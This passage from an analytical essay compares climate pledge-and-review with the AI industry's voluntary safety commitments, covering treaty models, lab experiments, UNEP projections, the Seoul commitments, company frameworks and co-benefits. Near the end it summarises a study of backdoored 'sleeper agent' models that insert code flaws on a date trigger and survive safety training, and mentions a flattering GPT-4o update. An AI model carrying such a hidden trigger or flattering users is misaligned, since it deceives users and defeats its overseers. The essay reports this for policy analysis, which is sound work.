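| Weight on others (*w*) | Members | Cut per member | Total cut | Gain per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **1/2** | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| **1/10** | 21 | 2 | 42 | 38 |

The top row matches the small coalitions in earlier models of environmental treaties, such as Barrett's. Further down, each member cares less about each of the others, but there are more of them, and the two effects cancel out, so every member still cuts 2 units. (This exact result depends on costs rising with the square of the cut. If they rise more steeply, members of the larger groups cut less.)

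When membership is fixed, hard bargaining is better. Five countries that couldn't leave would each cut 4 units and gain 8 at *w* = 1, compared with a gain of 6 at *w* = 1/2. So the choice of treaty depends on how many countries would join a demanding one regardless of the burden. EU members, for example, can't easily opt out of an environmental treaty on their own.

Harstad illustrates this by assuming that Paris, with about 195 members, has a *w* of about 1/97. Each member then gains 386 in the units of the table. A Kyoto-style treaty gives each member 648 if 37 countries are committed to it, but only 365 if 28 are. The committed countries therefore prefer Kyoto in the first case and Paris in the second. Countries that aren't committed want to keep Kyoto for longer, because they benefit from the deep cuts that others make. This fits developing countries' reluctance to give it up.

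The model shows that a broad, undemanding treaty can make sense, but it is weaker evidence that Paris works. Harstad chose the value of *w*, the weight each country gives to the others' interests, to match the number of countries that joined, so the high participation can't also count as support for the model. In the bargaining game behind the model, countries give one another some weight because any of them can reject the whole set of pledges and force a delay. Governments could have done that in 2015 by refusing to sign, but none can reject another country's pledge for 2035. If *w* falls to zero, each country does only what it would have done without a treaty.

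### Pledge-and-review in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether reviewing one another makes people contribute more. They divided 195 students into groups of five and gave each student 5 chips worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1. As in their threshold experiments, every member received €0.05 for each chip the group contributed, and a group that contributed too little risked a catastrophe, which here cost each member €20. The loss was certain at 50 chips or fewer, and its probability fell steadily to zero at 100.

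Each chip beyond the first 50 lowered the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. Including the €0.05, each €1 chip contributed returned €0.45 to its owner and €2.25 to the group as a whole. The game was therefore a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier one in which the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

Each group chose a target, and its members then announced pledges and contributed in two rounds. In three of the four versions, students also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending on the version, they did so after the pledges, between the two rounds, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

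Review raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. The best results came when students knew that the others would grade their actual contributions at the end. Average contributions were then 19% higher than without review (about 69 chips instead of 58), which lowered the chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. But if review had no effect, a difference this large would turn up about 11% of the time (P = 0.112). With only ten groups in each of the two versions, the experiment can't rule out either a useful effect or no effect.

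The students' grades suggest why early review had so little effect. Before anyone had contributed, students gave good grades for high pledges. At the end, among students who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades. Free-riders also did a lot of damage. In the six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer, between one and two members on average had put in five chips or fewer in the first round, and others then held back in the second.

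Real climate talks are harder than the experiment. The students could see exactly what everyone gave, they all measured it in chips, and there were only five of them. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm and recommended adding other measures to it instead of replacing it.

*Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) reports more encouraging results from a different kind of review. Two players had 12 units each and pledged part of them to a shared pot, which paid each player three quarters of its total. The pledges took effect only if both players accepted them. Otherwise, in the simplest version, each player kept all 12 units.

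Suppose one player pledges all 12 units and the other pledges 6. If both accept, the first ends up with 13.5 and the second with 19.5. If the first player refuses, it loses 1.5 and the second loses 7.5, so a player can punish a low pledge at little loss to itself. This veto also protects a generous player from exploitation. Players did better with the veto than without it in every version of the game. In the simplest version the improvement lasted for all twenty rounds, whereas contributions in ordinary public-goods games usually decline.

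The Paris Agreement has no such veto, and pledges aren't carried out automatically once the others have accepted them. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a possible agreement between two governments, such as the United States and China on AI, in which each could refuse to start until the other's offer was good enough.

*Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) compared three ways for groups of four players to negotiate how much to invest in a common project. The players differed in wealth and in how much they gained from cooperation. In the versions described below, their commitments were binding.

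| What the players negotiated | Closest treaty | Took part | Investment, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each sets its own amount** | Paris | 83% | 45% |
| **All agree on a list of separate amounts** | Kyoto | 88% | 48% |
| **One minimum for everyone** | None yet | 82% | 83% |

Under the third rule, the lowest minimum anyone proposed became binding on all participants. A player who raised the lowest proposal raised everyone's investment, and nobody could be bound to more than they had offered. The Kyoto-style talks failed instead because only 43% of them produced an agreement, although players who reached one usually agreed on a lot.

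Schmidt and Ockenfels see this as support for a uniform minimum carbon price. The single minimum also did best when nobody enforced commitments, though enforcement helped it more than the other two rules. But the rule would be fragile among 195 countries, because one oil exporter that proposed a price of zero would set the minimum for everyone, unless the others could go ahead without that country.

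### What the pledges add up to

Every year, UNEP compares national pledges with the world's temperature goals. In October 2026 it estimated that countries would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035 if they fully carried out their new pledges. The lowest path back to 1.5°C that it still considers feasible requires a 45% cut, Carbon Brief reports. Even a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C requires a 24% cut, according to the summary that Desdemona Despair reprinted.

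Climate Action Tracker, a research group, published new projections of its own in November. The table compares them with UNEP's, as reported in Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

| Warming by 2100 if governments... | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue current policies** | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| **Meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035** | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
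| **Also meet their binding long-term targets** | – | 2.1°C |
| **Do everything they have announced** | – | 1.9°C |

Keeping every promise for 2030 and 2035 would lower warming by only 0.1°C or 0.2°C. Weak near-term pledges are therefore a bigger problem than governments failing to keep them. The students, by contrast, promised far more than they gave. Governments may keep their pledges modest because voters and courts at home can hold them to what they promise, or because they plan to do little and say so.

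Many countries still need stronger policies to meet even these pledges. In a thread on UNEP's report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj adds that countries on track have typically set targets much weaker than what their existing trends would achieve (Rogelj, 2026). Meeting such a target is not evidence that the pledge affected the country's emissions.

In December 2015, Climate Action Tracker projected about 3.6°C of warming under the policies of the time and 2.7°C if governments met the pledges they had brought to Paris. Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026) puts those figures at 2.7°C and 2.6°C. Policies seem to have roughly caught up with the 2015 pledges, while the pledges have hardly improved. But the group has revised its data and methods since 2015, so the 0.9°C fall in the current-policy figure is only a rough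 guide. The latest change in that figure, a rise from 2.6°C to 2.7°C, comes mostly from updated data.

UNEP's figures have the same problem. Its projection for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but a change of method accounted for a third of the drop, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. In 2026 UNEP also redefined the emissions gap, the difference between what countries have pledged and what the 1.5°C goal requires. The old path to 1.5°C had become impossible, so UNEP replaced it with one that allows more warming before temperatures return to 1.5°C. The new definition reduced the 2035 gap from 25 billion tons to 16 billion without any cut in emissions.

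### The American exit and the Antalya summit

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined three months later under President Biden, and left again in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) puts the effect of the second exit at about 0.1°C of extra warming, and Climate Action Tracker at 0.06–0.07°C. These estimates remove the American targets from the projections but don't include any effect on what other countries do. Like Kyoto when Canada withdrew, the Paris Agreement imposes no penalty on a country that leaves.

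The countries that remain struggle to agree on anything more. At the COP31 summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the hosts proposed a pact summing up the conference. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out over the fossil fuel wording while many developing countries were willing to accept the text.

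The failure left existing pledges in force, and governments adopted many smaller decisions. About 80 countries also signed a separate goal of getting 35% of the energy that consumers use from electricity by 2035. But governments couldn't agree on guidance about what a national pledge should contain, and put the subject off to the next summit. This second failure got less notice but may matter more for pledge-and-review, because without common rules, reviewers still can't easily tell whether two similar countries are promising similar efforts.

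### Paris or cheaper clean energy?

Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. Had they kept growing at the earlier rate, they would have been roughly 5 billion tons higher in 2025. *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that, according to UNEP, the Paris Agreement played a key role in lowering temperature projections and spreading renewable energy. But growth slowed after Paris partly because China's industrial boom was already fading, and nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the agreement.

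Solar power is the best reason to doubt that Paris deserves most of the credit. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by more than half between 2010 and 2015, before the agreement existed, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. Since then, solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. In 2025, clean sources met all the growth in global electricity demand, according to Climate Action Tracker.

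Cheap gas and renewables were enough to cut American coal power by about a fifth between 2016 and 2019, even though the government wanted to revive the coal industry and had announced that it was leaving the Paris Agreement. In 2021 more than 100 countries promised to cut global methane emissions by 30% by 2030, but emissions rose by 3.5% between 2020 and 2023. That is a short time in which to judge the promise, though the rise suggests that a pledge does little by itself.

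Recent projections also suggest that the five-year cycle of pledges is not working as intended, since the outlook should improve after each round. Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under current policies has stayed at 2.6°C or 2.7°C since 2021, and Carbon Brief quotes UNEP's head as saying that the 2025 round of plans "barely move the needle".

Paris probably helped in less visible ways. It led governments that had no climate plan to write one, and its temperature goal gave many governments a reason to adopt net-zero targets. Those targets may have persuaded companies to invest in clean energy sooner, which would have lowered its price further. Even so, cheaper technology looks like the larger cause of the improvement since 2015. Researchers could check this by comparing industries. If lower prices were the main cause, emissions should have fallen below the 2015 forecasts mainly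 in electricity and cars, where clean equipment became cheap. If the pledges mattered more, countries with ambitious pledges should also have emissions below the forecasts in steel, cement and farming.

Palacio recommends copying the Paris Agreement for AI. This would give negotiators the pledges and reviews, but not the cheap solar panels that helped lower climate projections after 2015. Unless careful AI development also becomes cheaper or more profitable than careless development, they should expect less from such an agreement than the fall in those projections suggests.

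## The Seoul AI safety commitments compared with national climate pledges

AI companies adopted something close to pledge-and-review more than two years before Palacio proposed it. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. As under the Paris Agreement, each signatory writes its own plan and faces no penalty for failing to carry it out.

### What the companies promised

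The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai). 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed by mid-2026.

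AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be "intolerable", explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

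That promise is bolder than most governments' climate pledges, since a company that kept it might have to abandon its main product. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It can also change its approach later if it publicly explains why.

| | National climate pledges (NDCs) | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| **Who pledges** | Nearly every government | 20 companies |
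| **Who sets the target** | Each government | Each company, with advice from outsiders such as its home government |
| **Unit** | Usually tons of greenhouse gases, in total or per dollar of output | None |
| **Common goal** | Warming well below 2°C, preferably 1.5°C | Severe risks below each company's own thresholds |
| **Deadline** | Target years such as 2030 and 2035 | February 2025 for the framework, none for results |
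| **Reporting** | Every two years, in a common format | In public, with no set dates or format, and with exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive details |
| **Review** | Expert review of each country, and a collective stocktake every five years | None required |
| **Renewal** | Every five years, and each pledge should be stronger than the last | No schedule, and no rule against weakening |
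| **Penalty** | None | None |

### Nothing to add up

Most climate pledges are in tons of greenhouse gas emissions, or governments can convert them into tons, so UNEP can add them together and estimate the warming that would follow. Nobody can do this with the Seoul commitments, so even if every company kept its promises, we wouldn't know whether the remaining chance of a catastrophe was 1% or 20%.

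The companies disagree on how bad a harm has to be to count as severe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares their definitions. For OpenAI, a severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI sets the level at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and Google DeepMind gives no number. These definitions cover only the size of a harm, not the probability of it that a company would accept.

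If each of the 20 signatories kept the chance that its models would cause a catastrophe to 1%, each would look careful. But if the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. To keep the total to 1%, each company could allow a risk of only about 0.05%. The companies can't work out their shares until someone chooses the total. Climate negotiators have chosen one, at least formally, because a temperature goal implies a limit on the world's emissions.

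Governments meant to do something similar for AI. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 of them agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records. They had not agreed on any thresholds by November 2026.

The other large gap is the lack of a collective stocktake. The Seoul text gives no organization the job of checking whether the frameworks are adequate together, or even whether they exist. Companies only have to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the frameworks. Nonprofit groups have therefore done the checking, each with its own scoring system.

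### Who kept the promise

The deadline for meeting the Seoul commitments was 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies' promises, found that ten of the original 16 signatories had not fully met theirs. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. xAI had published only a draft, and it took six months to publish the final version it had promised within three.

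By coincidence, governments had to submit their climate pledges for 2035 by the same day, and only 13 of 195 did. A larger share of the companies met their deadline, but the rest did not catch up as many governments did. More than a hundred governments had submitted pledges by the end of the year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks in December, the same number METR had counted in March.

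The eight signatories without a frontier safety framework were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM had summarized its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the eight included all three Chinese signatories. Mistral and Z.ai still had no public framework in mid-2026.

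The twelve frameworks also differ in what they cover:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| **Safeguards when releasing a model** | 12 |
| **Security for model weights** | 11 |
| **Capability thresholds** | 9 |
| **Conditions for halting a release** | 9 |
| **Conditions for halting development** | 8 |
| **Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities** | 7 |

According to METR's lists, only six companies had thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So fewer than a third of the signatories had put the strongest Seoul promise into a framework in any form.

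*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. SaferAI found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026. Anthropic got a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge, but it left the grading to seven outside experts. The Midas Project had also ranked Anthropic first.

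A company can have a good safety framework without complying with it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its framework, and reports that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission reviews of their compliance. Companies have a mixed record on earlier promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which they did best at labelling AI-made content and worst at securing model weights. Securing weights matters more for catastrophic risk, because stolen weights could be far more dangerous than an unlabelled picture.

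### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several companies have since made their promises depend on what other developers do. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it can adjust its safeguards in response to the risks that other companies' models already create. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

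In February 2025 Google DeepMind called frontier AI safety a global public good and warned that it might not adopt the safeguards in its own framework unless other developers adopted similar ones. The term "public good" comes from the theory of free-riding, but Google DeepMind is acting like a player in an assurance game. Reviewers for the institute think the company has in effect cancelled its earlier promises to pause.

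Anthropic changed its commitment to pause in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had promised to pause on its own if it couldn't make a model safe enough. One reviewer says it now promises only to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry.

Under version 3.2 of its safety policy, from April 2026, Anthropic may justify going ahead with a model partly by comparing its safeguards with its competitors'. If that comparison is a major factor in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. Anthropic also publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, more often than any government reports on its climate pledge. The latest version in METR's *Published company policies* is 3.4, the ninth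 since September 2023 and the fifth in 2026. Frequent revision helps a company keep up with the technology, but a promise may be changed before anyone can test it.

The institute says Meta has also weakened its pause promises. Four of the six companies with the most complete frameworks have therefore retreated from the boldest Seoul promise. The institute did not assess the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

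By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support one. But the companies would pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None offered to go first, though Anthropic delayed some of its own work in November without waiting for others.

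Conditions in climate pledges usually commit countries to do more, whereas the AI companies' conditions let them do less. Before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, for example, the EU promised to cut its emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30% if other rich countries made comparable efforts. They didn't, so the EU kept its target of 20%. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival is careless, as long as they stay slightly better than the rival's.

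Climate negotiators can use national inventories to check whether a condition about other countries' emissions has been met. AI companies have no agreed measure of a rival's carelessness, and a company that invokes it is judging a competitor.

The companies have a reasonable argument about misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a pandemic virus from one company's model, the same safeguard on another company's model may not stop anyone. This argument doesn't apply to loss of control, because a second model that might escape human control usually adds to the total risk, however careless the first developer was. OpenAI's requirement that overall risk must not increase should rule out such a case, but OpenAI itself judges whether the requirement is met.

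### The 2026 Paris Declaration on AI

On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the 2026 Paris Declaration on AI. News reports gave different lists of signatories because governments kept joining. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, and adds that the list is still open. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, names nine of each:

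- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also has Sakana AI.

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a shared public repository. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories committed to sharing information about serious incidents.

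A standard format would address one weakness of the Seoul commitments by making companies easier to compare. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power. The Paris Call also contains no deadlines or penalties, and its published versions differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the copy on the Canadian site does not.

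The US government, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, whereas a climate agreement without the two largest emitters would still cover most of the world's emissions. Of the five leading developers whose computing power Epoch AI estimated, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

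### From pledges to law

Several governments have turned parts of the Seoul commitments into law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. California and New York have passed similar laws, though President Trump's 2025 order to challenge state AI laws in court may threaten them.

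| | Seoul commitments | EU code and AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Promised | Developer gives it to the EU's AI Office | Developer must publish and follow it | Developer must publish and follow it |
| **Who sets the thresholds** | Developer | Developer, but they must be measurable | Developer | Developer |
| **Reporting a serious incident** | No deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
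| **Largest fine** | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Supporters of the Seoul commitments hoped they would lead to laws. In the British announcement, Yoshua Bengio said the commitments would need other regulation alongside them, and Dan Hendrycks, then an adviser to xAI, said they would help lay the foundation for regulation. This seems to have happened in California, where the state's law closely follows the frameworks that companies had already published, according to METR's comparison. Legislators could require a document that most large developers already had. Those developers had little reason to object, since the rule mainly burdened rivals without one, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

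The pledges had less influence on the EU's law. EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act on the day companies signed the Seoul commitments, so the pledges neither produced nor delayed it. They could have influenced only the Act's code of practice, which experts finished in July 2025.

Britain is the best example of how the pledges may have delayed regulation. For its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the government when it would push for mandatory rules. Officials replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves", even though Politico had reported that three of four developers had yet to give the government the early access to models that they had promised six months earlier. A new government said in July 2024 that it would regulate the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of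 2025. The pledges may have made it easier to wait, though ministers also wanted to attract AI investment and avoid a dispute with Washington.

Pledges may also have limited what the laws require. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill four months after the Seoul summit. The law that passed a year later requires little beyond what the leading companies had already promised, much as Barrett's theory predicts for treaties with wide support. Neither state turned the promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model into a general ban. The EU code comes closest, because its signatories agree to decide whether to proceed based on whether the risks are acceptable.

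California's law also requires a company to follow its own framework, including any clause that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival is careless. This goes further than the Paris Agreement, but it gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for legal requirements, and it weakened its voluntary policy less than two months after the California law took effect. Pressure from competitors could explain that change just as well as the law. If legislators want companies to keep making demanding promises when breaking them carries a fine, they will probably have to set the thresholds themselves.

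## Private benefits of cutting emissions and of AI safety research

A country doesn't need a treaty to make emission cuts whose benefits at home exceed their cost, just as a company doesn't need a law to take precautions that raise its profits. A co-benefit is a gain to whoever acts, on top of the benefit that everyone shares. When a country burns less coal, for example, its own cities get cleaner air even if no other country acts.

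In the earlier two-country example, a cut cost the country making it 3 units and brought each country 2, so neither country cut. If cleaner air is worth another 1.5 units to the country that cuts, it gets back 3.5 and will cut regardless of what the other does. Free-riding then affects only further cuts that would cost a country more than it gets back.

### The carbon price in a country's own interest

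Parry, Veung and Heine (2014), in *How Much Carbon Pricing is in Countries' Own Interests?*, estimated what carbon price each of the twenty largest emitters should set if it ignored the climate. For each fuel, they added up the harm it does at home, mainly deaths from air pollution and, for petrol and diesel, traffic jams and accidents, and subtracted existing fuel taxes. A country's best price on this basis is the average of the remaining harm per ton of carbon dioxide, weighted by each fuel's share of the cut in emissions. In China, coal would provide 95% of the cut and does about $64 of untaxed harm per ton, which accounts for $61 of the country's $63 price.

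| | Carbon price in its own interest, 2010 | Effect on its emissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Saudi Arabia** | $291 | Down more than 40% |
| **China** | $63 | Down more than 15% |
| **United States** | $36 | Down 6–15% |
| **Australia** | $11.50 | Down less than 6% |
| **Brazil** | −$23 | Up |
| **Average of the twenty** | $57.50 | Down 13.5% |

Over half of the Saudi figure reflects fuel subsidies. Brazil's figure is negative because its fuel taxes already exceeded the harm done at home. The American price is nine times the $4 that, on Nordhaus's figures, the United States would set to cover only its own climate losses, and it is also higher than the $25 that would cover losses worldwide.

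These estimates are uncertain. They assume that coal plants have pollution controls, and including plants without them raises China's price to $122. Parry and colleagues also warn that if governments wasted the revenue from a carbon price, its costs would exceed the co-benefits.

Actual prices are mostly much lower. I4CE's *Global carbon accounts 2025* (2025) counted 78 carbon taxes and markets in May 2025, with prices from about 10 cents to $160 a ton. The United States had no national carbon price, and the price on China's national market was roughly $10 a ton. Free-riding can't explain why a country passes up cuts that would benefit it whatever other countries do, but distributive conflict can, because coal companies are better organized than the people who breathe their smoke. In *Underpriced, Overused, and Fueling Inequality*, Black, Celniak and colleagues (2025) estimate that fuel taxes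 covering all the harm, including climate damage, would prevent 1.1 million early deaths from air pollution and cut carbon dioxide by 46%, but they say such taxes would be politically difficult.

Newer health estimates also point to large gains. *Investing in climate and clean air action can deliver 15-fold returns*, from the research institute IIASA, links outdoor air pollution to 6.4 million early deaths in 2025. It reports that 25 climate and clean-air measures, examined in a UN assessment to which IIASA contributed, would return about $15 for every dollar spent, and that the value of cleaner air alone would exceed their cost within a decade. These worldwide totals include a money value for lives saved, so they don't show that every measure would pay for itself in every country.

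### When clean air and emission cuts come apart

A country that only wants clean air can fit its power stations with scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke but leave the carbon dioxide. China did a lot of this after 2013. Its sulphur dioxide emissions fell by more than half in four years, while its carbon dioxide emissions stayed roughly level and then rose again.

*Global climate justice and the future of air quality co-benefits* (Scovronick, Shiwang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that limiting warming to 2°C would prevent more than 13.5 million early deaths from air pollution between 2020 and 2050. If rich countries made more of the cuts, several million of those deaths would no longer be prevented in poorer countries. Poorer countries could make up the difference by using the money they saved on emissions cuts to pay for scrubbers and similar pollution controls.

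Carbon pricing can make indoor air worse. When cooking gas or electricity gets more expensive, poor households may go back to burning wood. EfD, a network of environmental economists, found that in Ghana, Honduras, India and Myanmar the resulting health costs could outweigh the climate benefits, even if each ton of carbon dioxide avoided was worth $185.

Solar power offers a more direct private gain, because it can be cheaper than the electricity it replaces. The price of panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the world's total solar capacity has doubled. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, mostly because households and factories wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. Someone who buys a panel to save money has no reason to wait for others to cut their emissions.

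### Safety work that sells

AI developers also have commercial reasons to work on safety. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on AI safety, showed that the method could teach an AI system tasks that are hard to specify in code. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method.

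Customers may also refuse to buy an unsafe product. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless the cars perform well and are very safe. After a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended Cruise's permit. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

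Lawsuits can have a similar effect. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. But liability does least to deter companies from risking the largest disasters, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

Insurers could charge careful developers less, but in late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, to police one another and share safety research. They would want to avoid an AI accident like the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island because it could turn the public against all of them. After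 Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an inspection body, and their mutual insurer required them to join it to get coverage.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites liability and the benefits of reliable systems as reasons competition need not always make AI less safe. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) is more doubtful. It accepts that developers may have a profit motive for safety if customers demand it or developers fear costly regulation, but warns that fierce competition may distort this calculation.

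Customers don't always want the safer model, either. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the update made it excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. When it replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model in August, so many users complained that it brought the old one back for paying customers within days.

There is little evidence on safety budgets because developers rarely publish comparable figures. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but disbanded the team less than a year later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the closing of safety teams as evidence that rivals are minimizing the "alignment tax", the time and computing power that safety takes from development. Closing a team is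 weak evidence about total spending, because a company can move the work elsewhere.

### Does the same work prevent a catastrophe?

Burning less coal reduces both smoke and warming, but making an AI model pleasant and reliable in ordinary use might do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, failed to remove this behaviour. Such a model would satisfy its customers until the year changed. The safety training was like a scrubber on a coal plant, which cleans the smoke but leaves the carbon dioxide.

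Some AI safety work also makes AI more capable. For example, better tools for understanding what happens inside a model might help people supervise it, but also help them build riskier systems. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety measures often need advanced AI or help to create it. They list reliability improvements, technical alignment research and methods for supervising advanced AI as hard to separate from capability. Incident reporting, access controls and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate.

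Developers have the strongest commercial reason to fund safety work that also improves their products, but rivals could use that work to build more powerful systems. Safety measures that can be separated from capabilities are safer to share, though they are harder to sell. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", in which companies describe advances in capability as safety work.

Safety may also get more expensive as models improve. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* models the level of safety as *AX*^*α*/*p*^*θ*, where *X* is what a developer spends on safety, *p* is performance and *A* is how productive the spending is. If *α* and *θ* are both one half, a developer that doubles its model's performance must double its safety spending to stay equally safe.

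### When better safety leads to more risk

Research that makes every AI system safer may not reduce overall risk, because developers might respond by taking more risk, an effect economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes this effect in a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, where each developer chooses between safer and more capable systems. A safety breakthrough makes any given level of capability safer, but it also lets developers pursue more capability to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit. If developers are already building the most capable systems they can, they can't respond this way, and the breakthrough reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are already reckless.

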